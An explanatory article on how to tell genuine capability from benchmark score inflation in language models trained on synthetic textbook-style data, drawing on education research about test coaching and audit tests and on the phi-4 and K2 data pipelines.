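# Telling genuine capability from teaching to the test in models trained on synthetic data

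## What a benchmark score is meant to show about a model trained on synthetic data

Score inflation is a rise in test scores larger than the rise in the ability the test measures. The term comes from research on schools, where pupils coached for one exam may improve on it but not on another exam in the same subject. The problem takes a new form in large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Many of them now learn largely from text generated by other models, much of it laid out like a textbook, with explanations, worked examples and exercises. These models often score high for their size. Part of such a score reflects ability that carries over to new problems, and part may reflect preparation for the test. Developers also use tests to look for safety problems before releasing a model, so a misleading score can do more harm than putting a model in the wrong place in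 a ranking.

### How training works and who writes the text

A language model starts as a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, with random values. In pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. The model gets most of its knowledge and its command of language from trillions of these predictions. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset, often requests paired with good replies. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the successful attempts more likely.

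*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents the whole training sequence. The largest model was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens, then trained on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully selected text. It then went through reinforcement learning in five domains and, last, a round of fine-tuning. These stages overlap, because the team also converted tens of millions of fine-tuning conversations, most with answers from another model, into plain text for pretraining. A model can therefore be trained on questions with worked answers long before the stages meant to teach it to answer questions.

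Synthetic data is training text that a model wrote or rewrote. Rewriting is the simpler method. In the lecture *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining*, Tramel (2026), a researcher at the chipmaker NVIDIA, gives the example of a model rewording a sentence about California's electricity output in 2019 while keeping its figures. A model can also compose new material, such as a lesson or a set of exercises with solutions.

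The model that writes the data is the teacher, and the one that trains on it is the student. Distillation is training a student on a teacher's outputs to give it the teacher's abilities or behaviour. The teacher is usually the stronger model, as in the account of distillation in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), but it hardly needs to be if it only rewrites text. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) had teachers of several sizes rewrite web text and trained identical students on the results. Students averaged 15.3 out of 100 on twelve benchmarks with a 1-billion-parameter teacher and 14.8 with a 27-billion-parameter one. The facts come from the source page, so the teacher only has to reformat them. Solving problems is different because the teacher has to supply the content itself. The K2 Team reports that its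 model improved when newer and stronger teachers wrote the fine-tuning tasks and solutions.

Developers turned to synthetic text mainly because they were running short of human text. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) expresses the shortage as the ratio of available human text to the amount that would make best use of a given computing budget. The ratio used to be above 100%, but it is estimated at around 10% for the next generation of models, with about a hundred times the computation and ten times the data. Training on the same text repeatedly helps for a few passes and then much less.

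In 2026 synthetic text is ordinary training material, and open developers publish how much they use. Four of the K2-Horizon models trained on 22 trillion tokens. About 10 trillion tokens in the team's pretraining data are synthetic, and nearly 17% of the corpus is problem-solving with the reasoning written out. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a mix of 40% real text and 60% synthetic. For the model in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the data company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens, about 6.5 trillion of them rewritten web text. The SYNTH corpus is wholly synthetic and was built from 50,000 Wikipedia articles, and *It's All Training* (2026) presents it as sufficient for a model's entire training.

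The large commercial developers disclose less. European Union law requires a public summary of training content, and OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 among the models that generated synthetic data for it. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) names the Gemini 3 family as teachers. Neither summary gives the share of training data that came from each source, and the official form has no field for it. As Maynard points out in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, a developer ticks the same box whether it used a little of some source or almost nothing else. Outsiders therefore cannot learn from these documents how much of a leading model's training resembled a given test.

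### From a score to an ability

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule, used to compare models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and separated each into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, a popular collection of grade-school arithmetic problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is giving short answers to word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right number. The problems in GSM8K are a sample from a much larger set that the test's makers could have written, and the score is useful because it estimates how the model would do on the rest.

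Construct validity, a term from psychological testing, is how well a score supports a claim about the underlying ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), a thesis, observes that researchers commonly report benchmark results as though they were the same as general capabilities. In the review by Bean and colleagues, only about half of the articles gave any evidence that their benchmark was valid.

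A benchmark's sample of problems can mislead even when nobody has trained for it. Bean and colleagues mention AIME, a mathematics competition that contestants sit without calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score is poor evidence of how a model handles problems with large, awkward numbers. The choice of test can also reverse a judgement about training data. *It's All Training* reports that models trained on SYNTH reached the highest score in every size class on FActScore, a test of factual accuracy, with far fewer tokens than their rivals. Niklaus and colleagues trained a small model on a corpus of the same name, and it came seventh of eight on their twelve-benchmark average. The two set-ups differ in more than the test, but neither result is a measure of general ability.

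*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) explains why older machine learning practice had good reason to trust test scores. Researchers drew training and test examples independently from the same source, fitted the model only to the training examples, and scored it on the test examples. Any regularity the model learned in training would appear with the same frequency in the test and in future data from that source, so the test score was a fair estimate of performance on examples the model had never seen.

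Developers of language models don't draw the training data and the benchmark from one pool and keep the two apart. The benchmark is usually public, the training data includes a large part of the public web, and a developer can choose or generate more data with the benchmark in mind. According to Sculley and colleagues, once the answer to a problem is known, that problem and very similar ones lose much of their value as a test. The benchmark questions no longer represent the whole set they were sampled from, because training has favoured them over the others.

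Specialists disagree about how much harm comes from many people working towards the same public test, if that alone is the problem. Sculley and colleagues expected a great deal, and were surprised that image-recognition models kept nearly the same ranking on newly collected pictures after years of competition on one benchmark. They think the danger is leakage, meaning test information that reaches the model. Bean and colleagues are more worried, because developers who keep whichever techniques raise a popular score fit their methods to that benchmark even if none of its questions enter the data. The image-recognition result is only partly reassuring, since those models did not learn from text generated to improve weak scores.

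### One problem, four kinds of training data

Suppose a benchmark contains this invented question: "A baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 50 rolls. How many rolls are left?" The answer is 22. A student model's training data might have included any of the following.

| Kind of training data | Example |
|---|---|
| The test question itself | The baker problem, word for word, with the answer 22 |
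| A rewording | "Six crates hold a dozen apples apiece. Once customers have bought 50, how many apples remain?" Answer: 22 |
| A new problem of the same type | "A library has 9 shelves with 15 books each and lends out 48 books. How many books are left?" Answer: 87 |
| General arithmetic teaching | A chapter on multiplication and subtraction, with exercises about prices, distances and sharing |

A model that has seen the baker problem in training can produce "22" without doing any arithmetic. Training on the apple version helps slightly less, because the model has to connect rolls with apples, but the calculation and the answer are the same. A training item like this, with different wording from the test question but the same solution, is a semantic duplicate. Copies and semantic duplicates of test questions in training data are both contamination.

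Developers try to find and remove contamination, a process called decontamination. The usual method catches copies of benchmark questions. The K2 Team searched its data for runs of eight tokens that also occur in a benchmark question, scored the overlap, and deleted documents above a threshold. Its main count found 197,149 matches in 88,625 documents, including 5,218 matches from GSM8K. The two highest rates of contamination were in collections of model-written text, though even there fewer than three documents in ten thousand matched. *K2-Horizon* acknowledges that this method misses paraphrased or translated questions. The apple problem, for example, would stay in the corpus because it shares no run of eight tokens with the baker problem.

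The library problem is a harder case. Its answer doesn't help with the baker problem, so a model that has practised on library problems must still work out 6 × 12 − 50. It may have learned a recipe, which is to multiply the first two numbers and subtract the third. That is a limited ability, but it will correctly answer every question of this pattern, including new ones. If the baker drops one full tray before selling the 50 rolls, the right answer is 10, but a model with only the recipe will still answer 22. A gain that reaches unseen questions of the same benchmark but not related benchmarks is called shallow generalization.

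The K2 Team trained its models on 2.3 million synthetic records of programming work, all of which had the code in a folder called "/workspace". When tests put the code elsewhere, the models kept looking for that folder, and the pass rate fell by 40%. If the tests had used the same folder name, the scores would have given the team no reason to suspect a problem. The team has since varied the folder in its data.

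A benchmark score should reward general teaching, but no sharp line separates that from practice on one type of problem. Niklaus and colleagues tried several new formats for rewriting web pages, and the best was the mathematical word problem with a step-by-step solution. The student trained on it averaged 15.3, compared with 13.8 for the best ordinary web text. One of the twelve benchmarks in that average was GSM8K, a set of math word problems. The higher average could mean that the rewritten pages taught the student to reason with quantities, or that they made it familiar with the kind of question in GSM8K.

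### The gap between a public test and a new one

The basic way to measure inflation is to write a second test. Its questions should be as hard as those of the public benchmark and of the same kind, and they must be held-out items, which means that they were never in the training data. A model's gap is its score on the public test minus its score on the new one. A large gap is suspicious but proves little alone, because the new questions may have turned out harder than intended. So the same two tests go to a reference model that did not have the suspect training, and its gap comes off:

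$$\text{inflation} = (P_m - N_m) - (P_r - N_r)$$

Here *P* is the public score, *N* is the new score, *m* is the model being tested, and *r* is the reference model. The figures below are invented.

| Invented example | Public test | New test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model under examination | 80 | 70 | 10 |
| Reference model | 62 | 60 | 2 |

The reference model loses 2 points on the new test, which is a fair estimate of how much harder the new questions are. The other model loses 10 points, so its inflation is 10 − 2 = 8 points.

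The estimate of inflation depends on the reference model. Ideally, this is the same model retrained without the suspect data, but retraining requires access to the data and enough computing power. Outsiders have to use other developers' models, and if one of those is also contaminated, its own gap will be too large and the estimate of inflation too small. With 100 questions in each test, and treating the four scores as independent, the standard error of the 8 points would be about 9, so the difference could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 questions in each test, the standard error would be about 3.

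The subtraction also assumes that harder questions lower both models' scores by the same number of points, which is doubtful when one model scores near the top of the scale and the other in the middle. *ConStat* (2024), a statistical method for detecting contamination, relaxes this assumption. It uses a set of reference models to estimate how scores on one test relate to scores on the other, and allows that relation to be curved. It then repeats the calculation on resampled sets of models to estimate how much of the result could be due to chance.

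A model with an inflated score can still have learned something, so the useful question about a high score is how much of it is inflation. In the invented example, the model leads the reference model by 18 points on the public test and by 10 on the new one, which neither model has seen. Inflation therefore accounts for 8 of the 18 points. Scores on real benchmarks can be mixed in the same way. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, but they also think contamination has probably helped raise its scores over the years.

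Even the 10 remaining points may not reflect general arithmetic ability. The new test has the same kind of question as the old one, so a model drilled on library problems would do well on both, and the gap between its scores would stay small. Detecting this requires an audit test, which is a second test of the same ability that no one has prepared for. Here, the audit test would need arithmetic problems that are structured differently.

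## What research on coaching students found

Education researchers distinguished learning from test preparation long before anyone trained a language model, and they came up with the audit test. In 1982 the psychologist Samuel Messick defined test preparation as any procedure done specifically to raise test scores. Under his definition, preparation can improve the skill the test measures, the skill of taking the test, or both. A pupil who spends a month on past algebra papers may get better at algebra, only at algebra exams, or somewhat better at both, and the new exam score could be the same in each case.

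### Four explanations of a higher score

In 2016, Arendasy and colleagues summarised the usual explanations of why coaching raises test scores. Hao, Baird and colleagues (2025) use the same list in *The Impact of Test Preparation on Performance of Large-Scale Educational Tests* to interpret some forty years of experiments. Coaching may familiarise pupils with the test's layout and instructions, so that they don't spend the first few questions working out what to do. It may teach them test-taking tricks, such as ruling out wrong options, guessing well and rationing their time. It may also give them test-specific knowledge, meaning the facts and methods that the particular test draws on. Or it may raise their general ability, so that they reason better about problems of many kinds.

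These explanations lead to different expectations when coached pupils sit a second test.

| Source of the gain | New form of the same test | Same topics in another format | Other topics in the same format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format familiarity | Gain remains | Gain mostly disappears | Gain remains |
| Test-taking tricks | Gain remains | Gain mostly disappears | Gain remains |
| Test-specific knowledge | Gain remains | Gain remains | Gain mostly disappears |
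| General ability | Gain remains | Gain remains | Gain remains |

A new form of the same test has fresh questions in the old style, and all four explanations predict that students will keep their gain on it. To tell the explanations apart, a researcher has to change either the format or the topics and keep the other the same.

Familiarity with the format can make a score more accurate. A pupil who knows algebra but misunderstands the answer sheet scores too low, and a little practice corrects that. Test-taking tricks are harder to defend, because they raise the scores of pupils who don't know the answers.

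### How much coaching raises scores

Coaching studies use tests with different scales, so reviewers convert each result into an effect size. This is the difference between the average scores of the coached and uncoached groups, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread:

$$\text{effect size} = \frac{\text{average of coached group} - \text{average of uncoached group}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

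Each section of the SAT, an American college admissions test, is scored from 200 to 800 points, with a standard deviation of about 100 (Briggs, 2005, *Meta-Analysis*). An effect size of 0.1 therefore means about 10 points.

Hao and colleagues pooled 28 experimental and quasi-experimental studies of coaching, all of which had a comparison group and adjusted for initial differences between the groups. Most concerned admissions tests or tests of English as a foreign language. The average effect size (*g*) was 0.26, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.42. If scores are normally distributed, a gain of that size moves a pupil from the middle of the uncoached group to above about 60% of it. Effects varied widely between programmes. The estimated standard deviation of the true effects was 0.37, which is larger than the average effect. If those effects are also normally distributed, about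 a quarter of programmes would do nothing or lower scores.

Courses close to the test did better than general ones. The average effect was 0.32 for courses that drilled pupils on the test's content and format, 0.33 for those that taught the tested subject without drilling, and −0.04 for those that taught broader knowledge or skills. Courses that taught test-taking skills had an effect of 0.35, compared with 0.05 for those that didn't. Courses that used commercial workbooks had an effect of 0.40, compared with 0.15 for those that didn't. The effect was 0.69 for pupils who already had some experience of the test or of preparing for it and 0.06 for those who had none, though the higher figure comes from only four studies. The number of teaching hours made no detectable difference. Courses that encouraged pupils to seek support and manage anxiety also had larger effects, but the evidence for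 this weakened when Hao and colleagues kept only the studies with the lowest risk of bias.

These comparisons are weaker evidence than the pooled average because nobody randomly assigned pupils to the same course with or without a workbook, so other differences between the courses may explain the results. The result for broad courses also conflicts with a 1983 review by Bangert-Drowns and colleagues, who put the effect of training in broad cognitive skills at 0.66. Their figure is weak evidence because it came from a single study, but the disagreement is a reason not to conclude that general teaching fails to raise test scores.

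Hao and colleagues found that neither timed practice tests nor sample questions made a clear difference. Courses with a timed practice test had an average effect of 0.19 and courses without one 0.29, a difference well within chance. Kulik and colleagues had found a much larger effect in 1984, when they pooled 40 studies of pupils who took a practice test before the real one. Practice on an identical form of the test raised scores by 0.42 standard deviations, and practice on an alternate form raised them by 0.23. The difference between these two gains, 0.19, is a rough estimate of what pupils gain from having seen the actual questions.

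The two reviews can both be right, because Kulik and colleagues compared practice with no practice, whereas Hao and colleagues compared courses containing practice tests with other courses. Hao and colleagues also suggest that real exams rarely repeat the practice questions and require knowledge that repeated testing doesn't supply.

Research on the SAT has found smaller effects. Becker's 1990 review put them at 0.09 standard deviations for the verbal section and 0.16 for mathematics, or 9 and 16 points. *The Source of Lake Wobegon* (Phelps, 2010) reports that these figures come from 21 published studies with comparison groups. The average across all 70 of Becker's estimates was 30 points a section, but some of those estimates came from studies with no uncoached group. Students tend to improve on a second attempt even without coaching, so estimates from those studies include that improvement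 as well as any effect of coaching.

Briggs checked Becker's statistical models against 24 estimates from newer studies. The models' predictions were typically wrong by 14 to 29 points, about as much as the effects themselves. In one model, practice on sample questions added over 23 points. Only two of the 70 estimates came from programmes without such practice, and one of these, a speed-reading course for university freshmen, accounted for much of the apparent benefit. In the studies that randomly assigned pupils to coaching, the median effects were 12 points in mathematics and 14 in the verbal section.

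Briggs, and later Domingue and Briggs, found similar figures for mathematics in survey data. Pupils in a large American survey who had used a private tutor or a commercial course gained about 13 to 15 points more on SAT mathematics than others, with no significant extra gain on the verbal section. These figures agree with the randomised ones but are weaker evidence, because families who pay for coaching differ from those who don't.

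*Are Large Admissions Test Coaching Effects Widespread?* (2023), funded by the College Board, which owns the SAT, looked for signs of much larger effects. It followed 120,384 pupils through four years of the SAT and its preliminary version. Scores rose by similar amounts in the early years, when little depended on them, and in the run-up to the real test. Scores improved more than expected for 3.4% of pupils from better-off families and 1.1% of those from poorer ones.

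All these figures are for the test that pupils prepared for. Only four of the studies in Hao and colleagues' review also gave pupils a different test of similar skills. One checked whether a course for IELTS, an English exam for university applicants, improved results on an Oxford placement test. Another checked whether coaching in standardised essay writing helped with personal statements and complaint letters. The average effect on the second tests was 0.06, which was not statistically significant. We would expect this if pupils had gained format familiarity, tricks and test-specific knowledge, and it is evidence against a rise in general ability. But with only four studies, the review could easily have missed a modest amount of transfer.

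### Score inflation and the audit test

SAT courses are short, and pupils take them on top of their ordinary lessons. When newspapers and officials judge schools by test results, teachers have reason to change the lessons themselves. In an interview with Education Week (2008), the education researcher Daniel Koretz compared a test to an opinion poll, since both rely on a small sample. If teachers concentrate on the parts of the subject that appear in the test and neglect the rest, scores rise more than pupils' knowledge of the subject does. This can happen even when a test is perfectly aligned with the curriculum, because the test still leaves most of the curriculum out.

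Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, looked for this in the third grade of a large, poor urban school district in the United States. Up to 1986 the district used a commercial multiple-choice test, called Test C in the study, and then switched to another, Test B. In 1990 the researchers gave Test C again to 840 pupils in 36 schools. Teachers had had no reason to prepare pupils for Test C since the switch, so it could serve as an audit test.

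The district reported scores as grade equivalents, which count ten months to a school year, so 3.7 is typical of a pupil seven months into third grade. In mathematics, the median school scored 4.25 on Test C in 1986. The median fell to 3.7 when the district introduced Test B and was back at about 4.3 by 1990, which looked like a full recovery. When Test C was repeated, however, the median school scored 3.83, four months below the 1986 result. The score was 3.7 when measured against newer national norms, six months below the result on Test B.

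The researchers also compared individual pupils' scores on Test B with their scores on one of three other tests. A parallel form of Test B had new questions in the same style. Test C was the district's old test. An alternate test covered the same content as Test B in other formats, including open-ended questions and multiple-choice questions with more than one right answer. The table gives the change in pupils' national percentile rank from Test B to the other test.

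| Second test | Mathematics | Reading | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel form of Test B | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Test C | −16 | −4 | −13 |
| Alternate test | −15 | −7 | No result |

Open-ended questions are harder, so pupils would have done worse on the alternate test even without any inflation. To allow for this, the researchers calibrated the alternate test against Test B in two other districts, one where little depended on test results and one with high stakes but a different test. These districts served the same purpose as a reference model in the gap comparison for language models. After the adjustment, pupils in the district under study still scored 15 percentile points lower in mathematics.

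Scores barely changed on the parallel form. Checking the district's results with new questions in the style of Test B would therefore have made the gains look sound. Test C and the alternate test exposed the problem because they differed from Test B in topics or question format.

The evidence for reading is weaker. In grade equivalents, the median pupil did as well on Test C as on Test B. The district's reading scores had risen by only one month between 1987 and 1990, so there was little gain to inflate.

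### Leaked questions or narrow teaching

Phelps, an education researcher and a defender of standardised testing, blames inflated scores on lax security instead. His argument starts in the late 1980s, when John Jacob Cannell, a physician in West Virginia, discovered that every American state using nationally normed tests reported results above the national average, and suspected cheating. Schools bought these tests off the shelf and ran them without outside supervision. They could reuse the same questions for years, and teachers could see the questions in advance. In *The "Teaching to the Test" Family of Fallacies* (2017), Phelps points out that only one of the tests Cannell examined carried formal consequences. Licensing exams and the SAT have high stakes but tight security, and he finds no sign of inflation in them.

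Phelps also rejects the 1991 experiment. The researchers kept the names of the district and the tests secret, so nobody can repeat it. A curriculum may change in four years, and two tests of third-grade mathematics need not cover the same topics. Pupils may also make less effort on a test that doesn't count. Staradamskis, in a review of Koretz's book *Measuring Up*, adds that the researchers never published a comparison of the two tests' content. He also quotes Koretz, who later called the district's stakes "tame" by modern standards because the only pressure came from publicity and exhortation.

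Results from the 1991 experiment count against much of this. If teachers had drilled pupils on leaked questions from Test B, those pupils should have done worse on the parallel form, whose questions were new. Lack of effort should have lowered their scores too, because the parallel form didn't count either. But there was almost no loss in three subjects. Koretz and colleagues acknowledge that having just taken Test B could have helped pupils on the parallel form and hidden some of the loss, and the comparison involved only about 135 pupils. Still, practice would have had to cancel a large loss almost exactly in all three subjects, which is unlikely. As for differences in content, the researchers wrote the alternate test to match both Test B and the district's curriculum, and mathematics scores were much lower on that test too.

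Phelps's own statistics give little support to the security explanation. Across 20 states, he found no detectable relation between how tight test security was and how much scores were inflated. States with high-stakes tests had somewhat less inflation, though that result was uncertain. He cautions that some states may have described the security of a different test from the one with the inflated scores, so the analysis can't rule his explanation out either. Koretz, answering another critic in Education Next's *A Realistic Perspective on High-Stakes Testing*, cites 25 years of research in which inflation was common and often very large.

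Part of the dispute is about what a score is supposed to measure. Phelps asks why a child taught one state's mathematics curriculum should do equally well on a test written for another's. If the score is meant only to show that the child learned that curriculum, a drop on the other test doesn't count against it. Koretz and colleagues assume that parents and officials read the score as a measure of mathematics in general, and for that purpose the drop matters.

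Leaked questions and narrow teaching can also occur together. Phelps's point about effort is a real problem for audit tests, since pupils usually know which test counts. Koretz and others have since tried placing audit questions inside the official test, where pupils have the same reason to try on them as on the other questions. *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (2016) describes the first three trials, in mathematics tests for three grades. The added questions often gave the expected results where earlier research had documented inflation.

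### Whether coached scores still predict later performance

In 1998, Allalouf and Ben-Shakhar studied 274 pupils preparing for the Israeli university entrance test. Coaching raised their scores but left the test's predictive validity, its correlation with later performance, essentially unchanged. One might expect predictive validity to fall if coaching raises scores without improving anything else. Hao and colleagues cite several other studies in which preparation raised scores without improving prediction.

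Coaching can inflate test scores without changing their correlation with later grades, so an unchanged correlation doesn't rule out inflation. If coaching added exactly 20 points to every student's score and taught them nothing, the students would keep the same order and the same gaps between their scores, and the correlation would stay the same. The inflation would matter when a university compared coached applicants with uncoached ones, because the coached group would do worse than its scores predicted. A better check is whether coached and uncoached students with equal scores go on to get equal results.

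That check needs many students. If coaching raised scores by 0.26 standard deviations, the average in Hao and colleagues' review, but none of that gain reflected real ability, and the test correlated at 0.5 with later grades, the university would overestimate coached students' grades by 0.13 standard deviations. With 274 students divided evenly between two groups, the standard error of the comparison would be about 0.1, so a study of that size would probably miss the bias. The findings on prediction are evidence against the idea that coaching scrambles the ranking of candidates, but they provide much less evidence about how much of the average gain is real.

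### Where the comparison with language models holds

The same reasoning applies almost unchanged to models. Practicing on an identical form is like training on copied benchmark questions, and practicing on an alternate form is like training on new problems of the same type. The parallel form of Test B corresponds to held-out items written in the style of a benchmark. In the district, testing with such items would not have revealed a shortfall of about 15 percentile points.

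The sizes of these effects don't carry over to models. In the SAT studies that Briggs examined, coaching averaged about 16 hours where researchers assigned pupils at random and about 36 hours elsewhere. Phelps cites research showing that doubling the effort doesn't double the gain, and that much larger gains would take nearly as much time as full-time schooling. Developers of language models don't face that limit on time. The K2 Team's 2.3 million synthetic records of programming work are far more practice than any pupil could get through. The 10 or 20 points typical of SAT coaching therefore don't limit how far practice can raise a model's score. That much varied practice might also teach the underlying skill, and research on short courses for teenagers offers little guidance on how much of the gain would reflect that skill and how much would be specific to the test.

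The timing of coaching also differs between pupils and models. Pupils take a coaching course after years of ordinary schooling, so researchers can test them before and after it. Pretraining data often includes exercises, so there may be no earlier version of a model that had general training but no test practice.

Experiments on models can be much better controlled than studies of coaching. A developer can retrain a model with the suspect exercises replaced by other text, whereas a researcher can't remove lessons from a child's memory. A developer can also make two copies of a partly trained model and continue training them on different data. Because the copies start with identical parameters, they don't have the differences in family income, motivation and earlier schooling that confound coaching studies. Some random variation remains, for instance from the order of the training text, but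 developers can measure it by repeating the runs.

Experimenters can also alter the training data to test each explanation of a gain separately. One copy of the model might train on exercises that cover the benchmark's topics in a different format, and another on exercises that use its format but cover different topics. Coaching studies usually compare whole courses that combine format practice, tricks and subject teaching. With models, even outsiders can separate these ingredients if they use small models whose training data is open.

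## How textbook-style training data is made and how test content gets into it

Microsoft Research hasn't released the training data for phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from December 2024, but *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Aneja and colleagues, 2024) describes the main steps in making that data and shows how changes to it affected benchmark scores. Although newer models have long overtaken phi-4, it remains one of the best-documented attempts to train a model largely on exercises. It belongs to a series that began in 2023 with phi-1, a small programming model.

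The team created 50 broad types of synthetic dataset, totaling about 400 billion tokens. Each type had its own source material and sequence of prompts. The teacher model was GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's strongest models at the time.

### From a web page to an exercise

Each dataset starts from seeds, pieces of existing text for the teacher to work on. The team selected educational web pages, books and code, cut them into passages, and scored each for its facts and reasoning. It also collected tens of millions of questions from websites, forums and existing datasets. Benchmark questions can enter here because benchmark writers often take questions from the same websites. Abdin and colleagues mention MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of academic and professional subjects, and warn that variants of some test sets circulate on data-sharing platforms.

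Next, the teacher finds chains of deduction in a passage and turns them into questions with answers. For example, a page on braking might become a question about a car's stopping distance at a given speed. The team found these questions far more effective as training data than the original passages, based on academic benchmarks and its own. But if a page explains a benchmark question, the teacher may write a semantic duplicate of that question.

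Many of the collected questions had no reliable answer, so the team had a model answer each one several times. With ten attempts, for example, the team would discard a question as too easy if all ten answers agreed, and as too hard or ambiguous if no two did. If six of the answers were 22, the team would keep the question and treat 22 as correct. This filtering probably removes some benchmark questions by accident, since a model that has memorised a question will answer it the same way every time, but it would keep questions the model only half remembers.

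The teacher, GPT-4o, then rewrites the seeds as exercises, discussions and reasoning tasks, and it can add test content from memory. It learned from a vast amount of text, probably including benchmark questions, so a request for a hard algebra problem could lead it to reproduce one from a test, even if the seed contained no test content.

In self-revision, a model criticises a draft and rewrites it to meet a list of requirements. In one published example, the first draft is a four-option question based on a scientific excerpt about stress and DNA. The model objects that the wrong options aren't misleading enough and that the question needs no outside knowledge, so the next draft brings in the hormone cortisol. It still has four options, as MMLU questions do. A student model that trains on many such exercises gets practice in the format of the test, even if every question is new. In one later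 round of training, multiple-choice questions supplied over half of the roughly 250,000 pairs of better and worse continuations.

For programming, the team often worked backwards from existing code. The teacher wrote an instruction that would lead to the code, and the team kept the pair only if code regenerated from the instruction closely matched the original. The team also ran synthetic code against tests, which can expose errors but can't show whether a program solves a benchmark problem. The HumanEval benchmark, for example, contains 164 short Python tasks, each with a function's name, inputs and description. If someone has posted a solution to one of these tasks online, the teacher could recreate the task by working backwards from the solution.

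The last step is to decide how much of each kind of data to use. *Phi-4 Technical Report* gives this mixture for about 10 trillion tokens of pretraining:

| Source | Share of training | Unique tokens | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 40% | 290 billion | 13.8 |
| Web rewrites | 15% | 290 billion | 5.2 |
| Filtered web | 15% | 1.3 trillion | 1.2 |
| Code, real and synthetic | 20% | 820 billion | 2.4 |
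| Academic papers, books and similar | 10% | 580 billion | 1.7 |

Web rewrites are synthetic as well, so more than half of the training text came from models. (The counts don't add up neatly to the 400 billion tokens above, and Abdin and colleagues don't explain the difference.)

To choose the shares, the team trained smaller models on different mixtures and compared their scores on eight benchmarks. Choosing a mixture this way can favour data that resembles the tests, though it can't give a model the answer to any question. A mixture with more synthetic text scored 0.8 points higher on average, but the team preferred a more balanced one because the higher-scoring mixture did worse on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge.

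The team also used PhiBench, a private benchmark with questions written by staff, to choose data mixtures and find weaknesses that new data could address. Its tasks include debugging code and finding errors in proofs, and the model that grades the answers gets detailed marking notes. Because the questions are private, they are unlikely to be in anyone's training data. But PhiBench is no longer an independent test of phi-4, since the team used it to make decisions about the model.

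### Which routes a text search can find

Test content can therefore reach the student by four routes, and searching the training data for benchmark questions works well for only some of them.

| Route | What a text search can find |
|---|---|
| Seeds that contain test questions | Copies, but often not rewritten versions |
| A teacher that remembers test questions | Only questions that it reproduces nearly word for word |
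| Prompts that imitate the test's format | Nothing, if the questions are new |
| Mixtures chosen by benchmark score | Nothing, because no test text enters the data |

Phi-4's filter deleted any training item that shared a run of 13 words with a question from one of 20 test sets. It then checked what fraction of 7-word runs a training item and a test question had in common. One match came from Orca-Math, a public set of synthetic word problems. The training problem asked how many oarsmen were in a boat if replacing a 53 kg man with a 71 kg man raised the average weight by 1.8 kg. The test question gave the number of oarsmen and asked for the new man's weight, which the training problem had stated.

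The filter exempted common 13-word runs, including standard lists of answer options, which avoids deleting ordinary text but also lets the layout of a multiple-choice test through by design. Abdin and colleagues acknowledge that rephrased questions can also get through.

The list of test sets didn't include TriviaQA, and late in training the team used TriviaQA questions as seeds for exercises that taught phi-4 to admit when it didn't know something. The TriviaQA results below predate these exercises, so the exercises can't have affected them.

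### Why developers want this kind of text

Abdin and colleagues argue that synthetic text presents reasoning in steps that a model can learn. A person may work out a problem elsewhere and write the final answer first, so a student model pretrained on that text would have to predict the answer before seeing any of the working. A teacher model generates each token from the ones before it, so its solutions tend to come in an order that a student can follow.

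They also argue that a model may fail to produce a fact in a chat if the fact appears only on web forums, surrounded by forum language. Rewriting the fact in the style of a chat reply makes it easier for the model to recall when a user asks.

Niklaus and colleagues rewrote the same web pages in different styles, which helps check both arguments. Students trained partly on textbook-like passages averaged 11.8 on the twelve benchmarks, the same as with the original pages alone, while students trained partly on varied questions and answers averaged 14.6. The benefit in this experiment therefore came from the questions. Practice with questions could help with both chat and benchmarks, since both involve answering them. Tables were the next best format after word problems, and the benchmarks covered both, with GSM8K for word problems and another test for reading tables.

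Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) give better evidence that arrangement matters in *Beyond Rephrasing*. They trained one model on complete synthetic textbooks and another on the same text split into separate sections. The model trained on complete books scored an average of 1.02 points higher across 28 benchmarks. Leaked test questions can't explain the difference, because both models trained on the same words. But the gain is small and comes from a single training run for each version.

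### What phi-4 gained and lost

The phi-4 team trained two experimental 13-billion-parameter models without ordinary web text to test how far synthetic text could replace it. One used only synthetic sources, and the other used equal shares of synthetic text and rewritten web text. The table compares these two models and the final phi-4 with phi-3-medium, the team's previous 14-billion-parameter model. All scores were measured after pretraining.

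| Benchmark | Synthetic only | With web rewrites | Final phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | +12.1 | +13.3 | +7.8 |
| MBPP (programming) | +5.0 | +7.6 | +6.8 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | +4.9 | +8.1 | +8.9 |
| GSM8K (word problems) | +2.2 | +1.8 | +2.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder academic questions) | +4.0 | +4.1 | +10.3 |
| MMLU (academic questions) | +0.8 | +0.3 | +3.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.0 | +3.0 | +1.1 |
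| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | −14.8 | −7.7 | −0.7 |

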